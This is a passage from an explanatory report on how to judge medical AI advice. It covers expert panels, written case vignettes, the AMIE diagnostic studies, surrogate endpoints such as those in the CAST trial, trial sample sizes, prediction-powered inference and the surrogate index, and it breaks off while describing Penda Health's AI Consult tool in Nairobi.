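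Evidence against relying on consensus comes from medical reversals, in which a trial shows that an established practice is no better than a simpler or older alternative, or is worse. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, reviewed ten years of *The New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 (38%) supported it. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) later identified 396 reversals in three leading journals. Doctors had used these practices routinely, so a specialist rating AI advice would probably have approved of a recommendation to use one.

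The 40% figure can't be generalized to everything doctors agree on, because researchers are more likely to run a trial of a practice that someone already doubts, and journals may prefer surprising results. Routine use is also a looser kind of agreement than a panel's verdict, because a panel can look at weak evidence and call a treatment uncertain. The carotid panel and the reversals are compatible if structured panels are better at recognizing what isn't known than doctors are in routine practice. But the reversals show that consensus isn't proof, even when it covers a whole profession.

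Panels seem to be more dependable where the evidence is already good. In one test, researchers randomly assigned experts to three panels that rated the same patient descriptions. Fitch and colleagues report that the panels agreed well on heart procedures, which had strong trial evidence, but that their agreement on hysterectomy, where the evidence was weaker, was "less than adequate". Each panel's verdict on hysterectomy therefore depended partly on which experts were assigned to it.

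A panel's result also depends on its members' specialties. Single-specialty panels approve more procedures than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary care doctors rate it lowest. A panel of surgeons and a panel of family doctors could therefore each reach a firm consensus on the same AI recommendation, one for it and one against.

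## How well do written patient cases predict performance in the clinic?

A vignette is a written case, usually of a patient, that researchers give a person or an AI system to solve. Most of the medical LLM studies that Chen and colleagues sorted used exam-style tasks or simulated scenarios like these.

Long before LLMs, researchers compared doctors' answers to a written case, or vignette, with what the same doctors did when an actor came to the clinic describing the same symptoms. In American clinics, the two were close on average. In rural India, practitioners did much worse with the actors than their written answers suggested.

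### How researchers build a vignette study

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM helps physicians with management decisions, such as which tests to order and which treatment to start. A panel of specialists and generalists adapted five cases from a medical podcast about decisions with no clear right answer. The cases came from real patients, with identifying details removed. In one, a 72-year-old develops an irregular heart rhythm after gallbladder surgery, and the physician has to decide on the first tests, blood thinners and later monitoring. Physicians received each case in stages and couldn't change their earlier answers after seeing the next stage.

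For each case, five experts agreed on a rubric through a modified Delphi process. They gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, up to a maximum for each question, and took none away for wrong answers. The heart rhythm case was worth 23 points, and the two published sample answers earned 21 and 8. The graders didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.80).

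The researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to use their usual reference works with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. The gap was 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) after the researchers adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

The assignment was random, but the endpoint was a rubric score, and randomization can't show that a higher score means better care. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that no particular score is the threshold for high-quality care, and that nobody has gathered evidence for the rubrics' validity outside their study.

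Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gap to 3.7 points. When a rubric has no penalties, it is hard to distinguish a thorough answer from one that just mentions more things. One of the researchers separately rated every response for possible harm, without knowing which physicians had used GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 earned more points, but their advice was not clearly safer. The likelihood of harm was medium or high for 12.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 14.3% without it, and the share that could have led to severe harm was almost the same (7.7% and 7.5%).

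### What a written case leaves out

The writer of a vignette has already decided which facts matter, which is part of a doctor's job. The table lists this and other parts of care that a typical vignette omits.

| Part of care | In a typical vignette | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | The writer has chosen the relevant facts | The clinician decides what to ask and what to ignore |
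| Missing data | The case contains enough to solve it | Records have gaps, and patients forget things or hold them back |
| Cost | Ordering a scan costs nothing | Someone has to pay for the scan, and the patient has to get to it |
| Follow-up | The case ends with the answer | The patient may not take the drug or come back, and the plan may have to change |

LLMs' diagnostic accuracy seems to depend a lot on whether they have to take the history themselves. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) cites automated tests in which general-purpose LLMs were considerably less accurate when they had to collect the information than when they received a finished vignette.

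Researchers can restore some of what a written case leaves out. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, a member of the research team played the patient, so the clinician had to ask questions. But the researchers told clinicians that this patient would answer any question and follow any instruction, so clinicians didn't have to deal with a patient who might not follow their advice.

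Vignettes remain popular partly because they are quick. According to *Clinical vignette-based surveys*, a review of the method, researchers can complete a vignette survey faster than they can review medical records or arrange visits by actors. Vignettes also make comparisons between doctors fairer because every doctor gets the same patient, whereas a doctor whose real patients do badly may have sicker patients.

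### Testing vignettes against actors

Researchers can check a vignette against what the same doctor does in practice by sending a standardized patient, an actor who has learned the case and presents it to every doctor in the same way. The actors usually arrive unannounced, so the doctors don't know which patient is the actor.

For *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, Peabody and colleagues (2000) sent actors posing as patients to 20 physicians at two American medical centers for veterans. Each physician handled eight cases covering four common conditions, both in person and as written vignettes. The researchers scored each visit, the physician's record of it and the physician's answer to the matching vignette by the percentage of criteria met. The criteria were the same for all three and came from national guidelines and local expert panels. The researchers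 later repeated the comparison at four sites, and UCSF (2004) published the results.

| Method | Average score, 2000 | Average score, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's report of the visit | 76.2% | 73% |
| Vignette | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical record | 65.6% | 63% |

In both studies, vignette scores were within about five points of scores from the actors' reports and were more accurate than scores from the records. In the first study, the vignettes also showed the expected differences between sites and between levels of training. This is good evidence that vignettes can measure the average quality of a group of physicians. The low scores for records probably reflect things that physicians did but didn't write down.

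Averages can agree even when a test ranks individuals wrongly. If one physician scores 80% with actors and 60% on vignettes, and a colleague scores the reverse, the two methods give the same average but rank the two physicians in opposite order. The criteria were also process measures, which score what physicians do. Because the actors had no disease to recover from, neither study could show how well vignette scores predict patients' health.

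### The know-do gap

The know-do gap is the difference between what clinicians know to do and what they do in practice. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The know-do gap in quality of health care*, measured it in Bihar, a poor state in India. They interviewed practitioners about vignettes of childhood diarrhea and pneumonia, then sent actors who described the same problems. The share of practitioners who prescribed a potentially harmful treatment rose from 20.9% in the diarrhea vignette to 71.9% with the actors. Practitioners also asked fewer diagnostic questions in practice than in the interviews.

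The practitioners were very different from the American physicians. Duke Today (2015) reports that 80% of the 340 in the study had no medical degree. But lack of training can't explain the gap by itself, because the same people gave much better answers on paper. The order of the tests can't easily explain it either, because the interviews came first and may have reminded practitioners of the right treatment, which would have made the gap look smaller.

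In slides about a similar study in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, the economist Jeffrey Hammer describes two common explanations. Critics of private medicine think providers use their knowledge to take advantage of patients, while critics of public medicine think providers know a lot but make little effort. A vignette can't detect either problem, because the person answering has nothing to sell and no patients waiting.

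Written answers don't always overstate what clinicians do. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* compared the signs of illness that Ethiopian health workers could name with the ones they checked in children. Although 84% knew to find out whether a child had diarrhea, only 41% did so. But more workers checked for blood in the stool (43%) than had named it (32%), though that difference could be due to chance. Clinicians may do some things out of habit that they don't think to mention, which could also explain why the American physicians scored slightly higher with actors than on vignettes.

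An LLM doesn't get tired or earn money from prescriptions, so there is no reason to expect its advice to get worse the way the Bihar practitioners' did. But when an LLM advises a clinician, the clinician still decides what to do. A high vignette score for the LLM is therefore closer to a measure of what the clinician and the LLM together know than of the care the patient will receive.

### AMIE with actors

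AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an LLM system that Google designed to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. Google's researchers have tested versions of it on actors playing patients and on real patients, so we can follow one system from simulation into the clinic.

The tests with actors imitate the objective structured clinical examination, which medical schools use to assess students. Candidates usually move between timed stations, meet a trained actor at each one and receive marks against a detailed checklist (*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, 2025).

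Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, used 159 scenarios, mostly from teaching laboratories in Canada and India. For each scenario, an actor chatted by text with the AI system AMIE and, separately, with one of 20 primary care physicians, without being told which was which. Three specialists, who also didn't know the source but had the correct diagnosis, then rated the conversations, diagnoses and plans. The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

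AMIE was no better than the physicians at getting information from the actors. It diagnosed about as accurately from transcripts of the physicians' chats as from its own chats, and more accurately than the physicians did. Its advantage in diagnosis therefore came from interpreting the information, a skill that vignettes also test.

Some features of the study favored AMIE. Physicians rarely interview patients by text chat, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. AMIE also wrote longer replies, which may have made it seem more attentive. Only ten scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new worrying diagnosis, whereas primary care is mostly ruling disease out. A system that is quick to suspect disease could do well in the study and still order too many tests in a clinic.

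Liévin and colleagues tested a newer version of AMIE on managing disease over time, and published the results in *Nature* in June 2026. Actors played 100 patients over three visits each, both with AMIE and with one of 21 physicians. Specialists considered AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit, compared with 72% for the physicians. At the third visit the figures were 98% and 81%. AMIE's largest lead was in how precisely it specified treatment details, such as the dose and duration of a drug.

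The scoring rewarded some of what AMIE was designed to do. Six of the 15 measures of plan quality concerned the use of clinical guidelines, and the reference plans followed British ones. AMIE retrieves and cites guidelines automatically. The physicians could consult the same documents, but they practiced in Canada and India and may not have known them well. Liévin and colleagues cite research in which experienced clinicians departed from guidelines more often than novices, so following a guideline closely isn't always a sign of better judgment.

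In the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), one referee called one of the cases "really contrived" and objected that nobody outside the study had validated one of the rubrics. After reading transcripts, the referee also questioned the standard of the physicians, one of whom had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. If the physicians performed below their usual standard, AMIE's lead over them in the study would exaggerate its advantage in practice.

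Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their cases had definitive answers, which made scoring more reliable, and involved little of the searching through records that real care requires. Case writers generally have to trade realism against reliable scoring, because ambiguity makes a case more realistic but also makes it harder for raters to agree on the answer.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE based on newer models in a Boston primary care clinic. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched by screen-sharing. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. The clinician they were due to see received the transcript and a summary.

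Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, a panel used their medical records to determine each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had included that diagnosis in its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases and had listed it first in 56%. Physicians also rated the diagnoses and management plans of AMIE and the clinicians without knowing the source. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the physicians rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

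AMIE's lead over physicians in the tests with actors had therefore disappeared, and it was behind on two measures. The most likely reason is that the clinicians could now read the patient's records and perform a physical examination, as they normally do, while AMIE had only the chat. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) gives this explanation for AMIE's weaker plans. It suggests that AMIE might do better with more information, but it also means that the tests with actors were a poor guide to how AMIE would compare with clinicians who had their usual resources.

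Real patients also tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in the earlier studies, especially on trust, and fewer than half believed it would keep their information confidential. Physicians who read the chats rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four measures that both groups scored, including empathy.

Several features of the study make the comparison between AMIE and the clinicians hard to interpret:

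- The clinicians had access to AMIE's suggestions. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had been able to read them, the clinician thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. Their diagnoses were partly the product of working with AMIE.
- The final diagnosis may not have been independent of AMIE either. In 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed it, so it often rested on the judgment of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list.
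- The raters judged the clinicians' plans from medical records. Records missed about ten points' worth of what physicians did in the studies by Peabody and colleagues, so the comparison may have been unfair to the clinicians.
- The blinding was imperfect. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases, and their guesses were right about 70% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

### What a study with one group cannot show

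Every patient in the Boston study received the same intervention, so there was no comparison group. The study showed that patients would use AMIE before a visit and that clinicians mostly found the result helpful. Because many urgent care complaints go away by themselves, it couldn't show whether AMIE made the patients better off. The researchers used the eight weeks of records to establish diagnoses and did not compare recovery with that of similar patients who hadn't used AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that, without a controlled comparison, the study can't support quantitative claims about AMIE's efficacy.

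Researchers could answer the question with a trial that randomly assigns patients to chat with AMIE or to prepare for the visit as usual. The trial could compare how soon each group got a correct diagnosis, how many unnecessary tests each group had and how many patients recovered.

The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, and they never had to in 100 chats. This result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no such events in 100 chats would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so if every patient had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant stopping about 44 chats.

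The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care, so it couldn't test whether AMIE would recognize a real emergency. A supervisor watching a chat can catch a dangerous statement but may not notice a missed diagnosis that harms the patient months later.

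## How can one test whether ratings predict outcomes?

When researchers can't wait to see how patients fare and judge an AI system by expert ratings instead, they are using the ratings as a surrogate endpoint. Drug researchers have long used blood tests and scans this way, and statisticians have worked out the conditions a surrogate must meet before it can replace the outcome. Correlation with the outcome is not enough, because some drugs have improved a measurement that predicted survival and still killed patients.

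### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect. If S is the surrogate, T is the true outcome and Z is the treatment a person received, the second requirement for an outcome measured once is:

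P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once we know a person's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they had tells us nothing more about their chances.

Suppose experts score treatment plans from 1 to 10, and some clinicians have an AI's help. To use the scores in place of measured outcomes, we would need patients whose plans got the same score to recover at the same rate whether or not the clinician had the AI. Ratings that measure only correctness will often fail this test. If a dense answer from one source and a plain answer from another get the same score, but fewer people understand the dense one, the source still helps predict the outcome after we know the score.

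It is hard to confirm that a surrogate meets Prentice's criteria. Researchers would have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome among patients with the same score, and a small trial can easily miss such an effect. Even in a randomized trial, comparing patients with the same score is not a randomized comparison, because the score is measured after treatment is assigned. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, note that this leaves room for confounding, in which a third factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

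### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Some people develop many extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. These beats start in the heart's lower chambers, and people who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) estimates that more than a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress the beats. According to Wiki Journal Club, earlier trials of whether suppressing them saves lives had been too small to be conclusive.

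The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave 2,309 such patients one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Everyone who got a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded well to it, as judged by the surrogate.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). *Preliminary report* (1989) announced that patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and that the researchers had stopped this part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

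Fleming and Powers write that the results stunned many people, and that the drugs probably had harmful effects that the count of irregular beats didn't capture. If a panel of cardiologists had rated advice to prescribe flecainide to one of these patients in 1988, most would probably have approved. They would have been right that the drug suppressed the irregular beats but wrong that it would help the patient live longer.

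The result applies to a particular group of patients, and a surrogate's failure in one setting is as hard to generalize as its success. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result too far, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Association between patients and association between trials

A surrogate is associated with an outcome at the individual level if patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the outcome. Trial-level association means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers need several randomized trials to measure trial-level association. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate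 effects account for.

The association across patients can differ greatly from the association across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses patients with breast cancer who receive drugs before surgery. In some of them, the surgeon then finds no remaining tumor. An analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients found that these patients later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44, confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). But the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (0 to 0.25), so knowing that a drug cleared more tumors barely helped predict whether it prevented relapses. Critics objected that there were only 12 trials and that they compared very different treatments, but even the top of the interval is a weak relation.

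In another group of breast cancer patients, the time until relapse or death was a good surrogate for survival at both levels, with a trial-level R² of 0.85. This is useful because it takes about six years for 20% of those patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict outcomes across patients but fail to do so across trials, and all three could apply to ratings of AI advice. One is confounding. A patient with a simple, mild illness is likely to get a plan that experts approve of and is also likely to recover, so ratings would predict recovery even if the plans had no effect, in which case rewriting them to score higher would not help patients.

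The treatment can also affect the outcome through something other than the surrogate, as the CAST drugs apparently did. For example, an AI system might improve written plans but make consultations longer, so that some patients leave before a clinician sees them. Reviewers of the plans would not notice that these patients had left.

Finally, people may react to the surrogate. Surgeons who find remaining tumor can prescribe stronger treatment, which narrows the difference in survival between a good drug and a poor one. Similarly, a clinician who distrusts a bad plan from an AI system may ask a colleague, so patients may do equally well under a system with worse ratings. The ratings would then be accurate, but raising them would not change the outcome.

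Only trial-level association addresses the practical question of what happens to people when a developer raises the ratings. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) describes early forms of the two levels, as measures that researchers can calculate from one trial. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate, and the adjusted association is how closely the surrogate and the outcome are related among people who had the same treatment. If an AI system raised ratings by half a point and recovery by two percentage points, the relative effect would be four percentage points of recovery per point of rating. But one trial can't show whether the next system would have the same ratio, so statisticians began combining trials.

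Testing this for AI advice would require a series of trials. Each would randomly assign people to one of two sources of advice, have blinded experts rate the advice from both, and follow everyone up to measure outcomes. The Kenyan trial of AI in primary care measured both ratings and outcomes, but a single trial cannot show whether differences in ratings predict differences in outcomes.

Validating a surrogate properly takes a lot of data. Fleming and Powers describe the evidence that American regulators reviewed in 2005 on blood pressure, one of the best surrogates in medicine. The evidence came from randomized trials with about 500,000 people and covered each class of drug separately, because each might have different side effects. Lowering blood pressure predicted reductions in strokes very well, in heart attacks and deaths less well, and in heart failure poorly. Ratings of advice might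 similarly predict one outcome, such as whether patients take the right drug, but be nearly useless for predicting another.

Even a validated surrogate can become less predictive. Across trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the tumor grew predicted its effect on survival with an R² of 0.98 when patients had few other treatments. In a later analysis, after more treatments had become available, the R² was 0.46.

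### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment harms patients even though it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate is good for patients on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls this the surrogate paradox. It can happen even when the treatment affects patients only through the surrogate, if the people whose surrogate improves are not the people who would benefit from the improvement.

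The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients. The standard plan, which experts approve of, is better for 800 typical patients but worse for 200 unusual ones, much as the standard operation on a dislocated hip was worse for Donabedian's Navajo patients. Clinicians who know the unusual patients usually depart from the standard plan, but most of these clinicians follow it when an AI system recommends it.

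| | Typical patients (800) | Unusual patients (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with an approved plan | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Recovery rate with another plan | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| Approved plans without AI | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Approved plans with AI | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Recoveries without AI | 580 | 108 | 688 |
| Recoveries with AI | 592 | 72 | 664 |

The AI raises the approval rate from 64% to 80%, but 24 fewer people recover with it. Giving everyone an approved plan instead of another plan would raise recovery by 18 percentage points on average, but most of the additional approvals go to patients whom the approved plan harms. A researcher who only compared patients within each group would miss this, because patients with approved plans recover more often than the others both without the AI (77% against 54%) and with it (70% against 52%).

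With enough past trials, researchers can estimate the risk that the next one will show the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain that this risk depends on the size of the effects as well as the trial-level correlation. If a treatment's effects are small, it can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome even when the correlation is strong. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a related measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets one conclude the outcome will improve too. Suppose past trials suggested that the gain in recovery, in percentage points, was four times the gain in rating, minus one, give or take two points. A new system would need to gain more than 0.75 rating points for the whole predicted range to be above zero (4 × 0.75 − 1 − 2 = 0). A smaller gain, even if statistically significant,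 would not rule out harm.

### Why outcome trials often end without a clear answer

The alternative to a surrogate is to measure the outcome directly, but many trials that do so are too small. A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the treatment really has an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two groups with event rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people they need in each group is approximately:

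n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose 2.0% of patients normally have a bad outcome and good advice would prevent a quarter of these, reducing the rate to 1.5%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005², or about 10,800 people per group. The researchers would then expect 216 bad outcomes in the group without the good advice and 162 in the group with it. Chance alone typically makes the difference between two such counts vary by about 19 in either direction, so a gap of 54 would usually be statistically significant.

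The required number depends very strongly on the size of the difference.

| What the trial compares | Rate in one group | Rate in the other | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that experts approve of | 50% | 63% | 220 |
| Deaths, as in CAST | 3.0% | 7.7% | 360 |
| A common bad outcome | 20% | 15% | 900 |
| A rare bad outcome, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| A rare bad outcome, cut by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
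| A rare bad outcome, cut by a tenth | 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |

A trial with far more participants than it needs to detect better ratings can therefore still be far too small to detect better health. CAST produced a clear result with fewer than 1,500 patients because the drugs did so much harm.

These figures assume that each person's result is independent of the others'. If researchers assign the AI to clinicians rather than to patients, each clinician's patients form a cluster with somewhat similar results, so each additional patient of the same clinician adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per cluster and the ICC is here the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 100 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.99, and the required sample rises from 10,800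 people per group to about 21,500.

A trial that is too small usually ends without a significant difference, whether or not the treatment works. With about 4,700 people per group, roughly the size of the Kenyan trial, the chance of detecting a reduction from 2.0% to 1.5% is about 46%, even before correcting for clustering. If 2.0% of both groups had a bad outcome, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.57 to +0.57 percentage points, which would be consistent with the advice preventing a quarter of bad outcomes or causing a quarter more.

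Evidence of no effect requires a narrow confidence interval. Before the trial, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, say half a percentage point. Afterward, they check whether the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. With 40,000 people per group and an outcome rate of 2.0% in both, the interval would run from −0.19 to +0.19 percentage points. That would be good evidence that the advice made no important difference, though it couldn't rule out a tiny one.

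Small trials also make it harder to test whether ratings predict outcomes. If each trial's estimate of the effect on health is mostly noise, the trial-level R² will be low even when better-rated advice does lead to better health, just as noise weakens a correlation between individual ratings and outcomes.

### Combining many ratings with a few outcomes

Researchers who can follow up only some people can still use both the ratings and the outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that combines a large set of predictions with a small set of real measurements, and uses the measurements to correct the predictions. The method was designed for machine-learning predictions, but it works for any rule that predicts an outcome from what is known about a case, including one based on expert ratings.

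To estimate an average outcome, the researchers take the average prediction for the people they did not follow up and subtract the average error of the predictions for the people they did:

estimate = average prediction (not followed up) − average of (prediction − outcome) (followed up)

Suppose 10,500 people act on an AI system's advice. Experts rate all the answers, and a formula based on older data converts each rating into a predicted chance of recovery. Researchers choose 500 of the people at random and find out what happened to them. Among the other 10,000, the average prediction is 80%. Among the 500, the average prediction is 81%, but only 74% recovered, so the predictions were seven points too high on average. The estimated recovery rate for the whole population is therefore 80 − 7 = 73%.

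The researchers would have reported 80% using the ratings alone, or 74% using only the 500. The method lowers the second figure to 73% because the 500 had slightly better prospects than everyone else (81% against 80%).

The gain is in precision. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

Here n is the number of people followed up and N is the number of others. With only the 500 people followed up, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. If the predictions have a correlation of about 0.68 with recovery, a variance of 0.09 and an error variance of about 0.102, the margin falls to 2.9 points. Without the ratings, the researchers would have to follow up about 900 people to get the same precision.

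Weak ratings help much less. With a correlation of 0.39, the figure for a single rater in the earlier example of noisy ratings, following up 500 people would give about as precise an estimate as following up 580 without ratings. Ratings unrelated to recovery could make the interval wider than ignoring them would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting predictions according to their quality, so that useless ones get little or no weight. In either version, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, bad predictions don't make the interval invalid.

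The basic method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the people followed up come from the same population as the others. Random selection ensures this only if the researchers can reach nearly everyone they select. For example, if patients who got worse stop answering the phone, the correction will be too small. The second is that the prediction rule is independent of the study's data, so researchers can't tune it on the same 500 people they use to correct it.

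A comparison of two systems needs a separate correction for each. If one system writes more persuasively, experts may overrate its answers by more, and a shared correction would leave that advantage in the result. The result also depends on which measurement the researchers use for the correction. If they correct an LLM grader's scores with expert ratings, they get an accurate estimate of what experts think but learn nothing about what happens to people.

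*PERRY* (2025) adapts the idea to evaluating decision policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, such as a treatment for each patient. It supplements scarce real data with auxiliary data and builds confidence intervals modeled on those of prediction-powered inference. Evaluating AI advice is a similar problem, except that a person may ignore advice, while a policy's action takes effect directly.

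### The surrogate index

Sometimes a trial's long-term outcome is not yet known for any participant. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index in 2019 for such cases. Researchers use older data that include both short-term results and the long-term outcome to build a model that predicts the outcome from several short-term results at once. They then apply the model to both groups in the new trial and compare the average predictions. The index is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], the expected long-term outcome Y for someone with short-term results S and background characteristics X.

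The table shows an invented trial with two short-term results, whether experts approved of the plan and whether the patient took the drug.

| Short-term results | Recovery rate in older data | Share of patients without AI | Share of patients with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approved, drug taken | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Plan approved, drug not taken | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Plan not approved, drug taken | 70% | 20% | 10% |
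| Plan not approved, drug not taken | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Predicted recovery | | 72% | 75% |

The AI raised approval from 60% to 80%, but 60% of patients in each group took the drug. The index predicts that recovery will rise by only three percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. Treatment in the new trial must be as good as random once researchers account for background characteristics. The short-term results must together meet a version of Prentice's criterion. And the relation between the short-term results and the outcome must be the same in the older data and the new trial.

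Including more short-term results makes it more plausible that together they capture the treatment's whole effect, but it doesn't remove confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how unmeasured factors affecting both the short-term results and the outcome can make the index overestimate long-term effects. In the invented trial, healthier patients may be more likely both to take the drug and to recover.

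The third assumption is especially doubtful for AI advice. If the older data come from plans that doctors wrote, a clear and thorough plan may have been a sign that the doctor had examined the patient carefully. An LLM can write an equally clear and thorough plan without examining anyone, so patients given its plans could be less likely to recover than patients given doctors' plans with the same rating.

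The index has been most successful at technology companies, which can check it against real outcomes across many experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects at day 63. The statistical conclusions from these predictions agreed with the measured effects about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a significant benefit at day 63. The overall agreement is probably high partly because many changes have no detectable effect, so both methods correctly find none.

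*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the index on a business's revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the business eventually received. Short-term figures were therefore useful for predicting the long-term result, but choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

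These successes involve an easier problem than predicting health from ratings. The Netflix models predicted later values of a quantity from early values of the same quantity. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies estimate long-run effects, calls such an early measurement an "autosurrogate". The medical equivalent would be to use patients' symptoms after three days to predict their recovery after two weeks. Early symptoms are probably a better candidate for a surrogate than an expert's opinion of the plan, since they already reflect whether the patient understood the advice, followed it and responded to the treatment.

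## Did patients do better when clinicians had AI advice?

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinics are among the few places where researchers have judged the same kind of AI tool by both expert ratings and patient outcomes. They did this twice in 2025. Both times, experts preferred the work of clinicians who had the tool, but patients did not clearly do better.

### How AI Consult works

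Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and treats conditions ranging from infant fevers to high blood pressure. Penda's first LLM tool, introduced in 2024, gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version in both 2025 studies, AI Consult, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis. It sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines.

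The model returns a color. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red shows a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision, and the patient never sees the tool.

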